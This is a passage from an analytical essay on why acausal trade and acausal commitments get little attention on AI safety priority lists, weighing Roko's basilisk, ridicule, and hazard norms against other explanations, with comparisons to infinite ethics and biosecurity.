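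Some people have given other reasons for leaving acausal trade aside. In a LessWrong discussion, participants considered a scheme in which civilisations that build a safe AI rescue those that fail. One participant allowed that something of the kind might happen, but called it exotic and thought it "doesn't belong in every conversation" about AI killing people. This participant was clearly trying to limit how many strange ideas came up, but trade between civilisations that can never meet would sound exotic even if Roko had never posted. Another user called acausal trade across a multiverse "fine and valid" but had the impression that it was not important in AI safety.

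These remarks come from a few people who were willing to discuss the subject. People whom ridicule had driven away would be the least likely to join such threads, so their absence proves little. The 2016 survey of LessWrong users does not help either, because it asked about anxiety and not about what people had chosen to study. A more useful survey would ask researchers in decision theory and AI safety which subjects they had considered and dropped, and why, without mentioning the basilisk until the end.

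### Whether research increased after the ban

Published work on acausal commitments increased after the ban ended, as it would have if the ban had suppressed research. Soares and Fallenstein's report on blackmail appeared during the ban, while Oesterheld's paper, Kokotajlo's post, the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda and nearly everything on open-minded commitments came later. But the ban was narrow, and AI safety as a whole was growing over the same period, so more people would probably have written about acausal commitments anyway.

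The timing gives less support to the claim about ridicule. The jokes continued after the ban ended, and by 2018 they were reaching a much larger audience. Oesterheld and Kokotajlo published their main works in 2017 and 2019, when the subject was easier to mock than ever. Ridicule did not stop this research, though there might have been more of it without the jokes.

A count of publications would have to allow for the growth of the field. If work on acausal commitments tripled over a decade while work on AI safety as a whole grew tenfold, the subject's share would fall by 70 per cent even though its output had risen. A fair test would also need to compare it with an equally abstract subject that nobody had ridiculed, because abstract subjects might lose share whenever a field attracts engineers. The works described here are too few for such a test.

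### Infinite ethics and biosecurity

Infinite ethics is a good comparison because it is about as strange and abstract as acausal trade but has no equivalent of Roko's basilisk, which inspired a pop song. It studies how to compare outcomes if the universe contains an infinite amount of value, in which case saving a life seems to leave the total unchanged.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention infinite ethics once, in the same sentence as decision theory. If the basilisk were the main reason decision theory gets so little space, we would expect infinite ethics to get more. Both get only a few words, which suggests that MacAskill and Moorhouse were setting aside difficult philosophy in general.

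The comparison is imperfect because it rests on a single sentence and because the two subjects differ. Infinite ethics is a puzzle about what is valuable, while an acausal commitment is something an AI might make and be unable to undo. Acausal commitments arguably have a better claim to a place on the list, so treating the two subjects equally could still reflect some reluctance about acausal commitments.

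Biosecurity, the effort to prevent pandemics and biological attacks, is a better test of hazard norms. Researchers have an obvious reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a pathogen could cause a catastrophe might help someone build it. Some effective altruists in the field say this caution has damaged their research. Senior people disagree about what is safe to discuss, and newcomers have trouble learning the limits. Many therefore concentrate on a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light. One professor sympathetic to effective altruism could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

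Respirators are a clear example of the effect on policy. Buying powered respirators for 80 million people, or 1 per cent of the world's population, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost roughly $8 billion a year, not including storage. An advocate would have to explain why a pathogen might be bad enough to justify this, and the explanation may itself be hazardous.

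These complaints support the idea that hazard norms can hold back analysis. They also show that such norms can arise without a basilisk, so any secrecy about acausal commitments might have developed without Roko. Hazard norms don't explain all the silence in biosecurity, however. A grantmaker in the field replied that the time it takes to publish, donor relations, and public relations were also obstacles, and probably easier ones to remove.

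Secrecy has not kept biological risks off the lists, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse put engineered pathogens first among destructive technologies. Readers already know about plagues, so authors can explain the general danger without describing how to make a pathogen. MacAskill and Moorhouse do so by citing the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's population.

Acausal commitments have no historical example like the Black Death that an author could cite to show why they might matter. The author has to explain how one agent's policy could influence another who predicts it, and someone who considers the subject hazardous may regard that explanation as the hazard. A norm that conceals only the details in biosecurity could therefore conceal the whole case for acausal commitments. The commenter who complained in 2010 that secrecy was slowing the theory made a similar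 point. But this problem had largely disappeared by the time MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their list, because Oesterheld, Kokotajlo and Critch had published the explanation.

### What MacAskill already knew

MacAskill certainly knew about acausal reasoning. He used the example of a bomb in the left-hand box to object to functional decision theory. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), he, Oesterheld, Treutlein and two others considered an altruist unsure whether to follow causal or evidential decision theory. They argued that if enough agents elsewhere reason as she does, she should follow evidential decision theory even if she thinks it is probably wrong.

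The argument depends on how much is at stake under each theory. Suppose the altruist is 90 per cent confident in CDT and 10 per cent confident in evidential decision theory. One act will save a single life nearby. Another will save nobody nearby, but it is evidence that 1,000 similar agents far away each save a life. The first act is worth one life under either theory. The second is worth nothing if CDT is right and 1,000 lives if evidential decision theory is right, so its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives.

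MacAskill therefore knew about acausal commitments when he left them out, and he had published a reason to take distant agents seriously even if one doubts the theory behind them. He was also willing to be named as Oesterheld's co-author. He may still have thought that an argument suitable for philosophers would seem too strange in a paper meant to influence governments and AI companies. His published work does not show whether that was his reason or whether he just thought other items were more important.

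### Explanations that do not need the basilisk

Most people never pursue the subject as far as MacAskill did. Someone who learned causal decision theory (CDT) at university as the standard theory may not recognize acausal commitments as a topic that could go on a list of irreversible choices.

Even people who reject causal decision theory may not see why acausal cooperation matters. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, the guide to Oesterheld's proposal, explains that the proposal combines two ideas that people usually keep apart. Many people believe that the universe is very large, but treat its size as irrelevant because they can affect only a finite part of it. Many also think that one should cooperate with a near-copy in a prisoner's dilemma, but treat this as a philosophical puzzle because near-copies hardly ever meet in real life. Only someone who puts the two ideas together will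 conclude that there may be a great many near-copies and that the puzzle has practical consequences. People can therefore overlook the subject without being hostile to it.

Acausal commitments may also have been left off these lists because there seems to be little to do about them now. A list of challenges is more useful if each one comes with something to work on. Supporters of work on acausal commitments have begun to suggest some projects. The Manifund proposal describes a team, based partly at Redwood Research, that would try to make AI systems respond well to requests involving decision theory. The team hopes to apply its methods in the stage of training where people's judgements shape a model's behaviour. The proposal also describes the subject as urgent and very neglected, though the applicants have a reason to say this because they are seeking funding.

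Other researchers plan to test whether AIs make crude commitments that would rule out better bargains later. In one example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. The demands total 120 per cent, so at least one must fail. This work would be useful even to someone who rejects acausal reasoning, because AIs in contact with each other can make the same mistake.

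Many people would leave the subject to later AIs, because humans cannot yet make their decisions depend on those of aliens in any precise way, and a superintelligence acting for them would probably do any trading. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it often makes sense to leave a problem to such an AI, but they name several exceptions. Some problems arise before the AI is available, and sometimes the chance to solve a problem disappears early, for instance because people set a precedent or learn which of them will hold power.

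Acausal commitments might fall under these exceptions. An AI's builders may fix its decision theory before anyone can ask a wiser AI for advice, and an agent that learns too much may lose the chance to make a fair bargain. The Manifund proposal uses the first point to argue that the work cannot wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse include nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences on their list, even though they think both will probably come late and that preparing for them now has limited value. They could have included acausal commitments on the same terms, so the possibility of leaving the problem until later does not explain the omission.

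This explanation is also not entirely separate from the basilisk, since some people may have started postponing the subject because of Yudkowsky's reply to Roko. But the argument from human limitations is reasonable, and people could have reached it without him. It also persuades some who do not consider the subject dangerous.

### Whether notoriety attracted people to the subject

The basilisk may also have introduced acausal reasoning to people who would otherwise never have heard of it. Most of the worried newcomers on LessWrong seem to have wanted reassurance rather than a research topic, but fears like theirs helped prompt at least one serious contribution, Critch's essay.

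It is hard to say whether the basilisk attracted more researchers than it put off, because the published record wouldn't show who first heard of decision theory through xkcd and later joined the field, or who heard the same joke and stayed away. But the attention went mainly to blackmail, which Critch considered a distraction from more normal kinds of trade.
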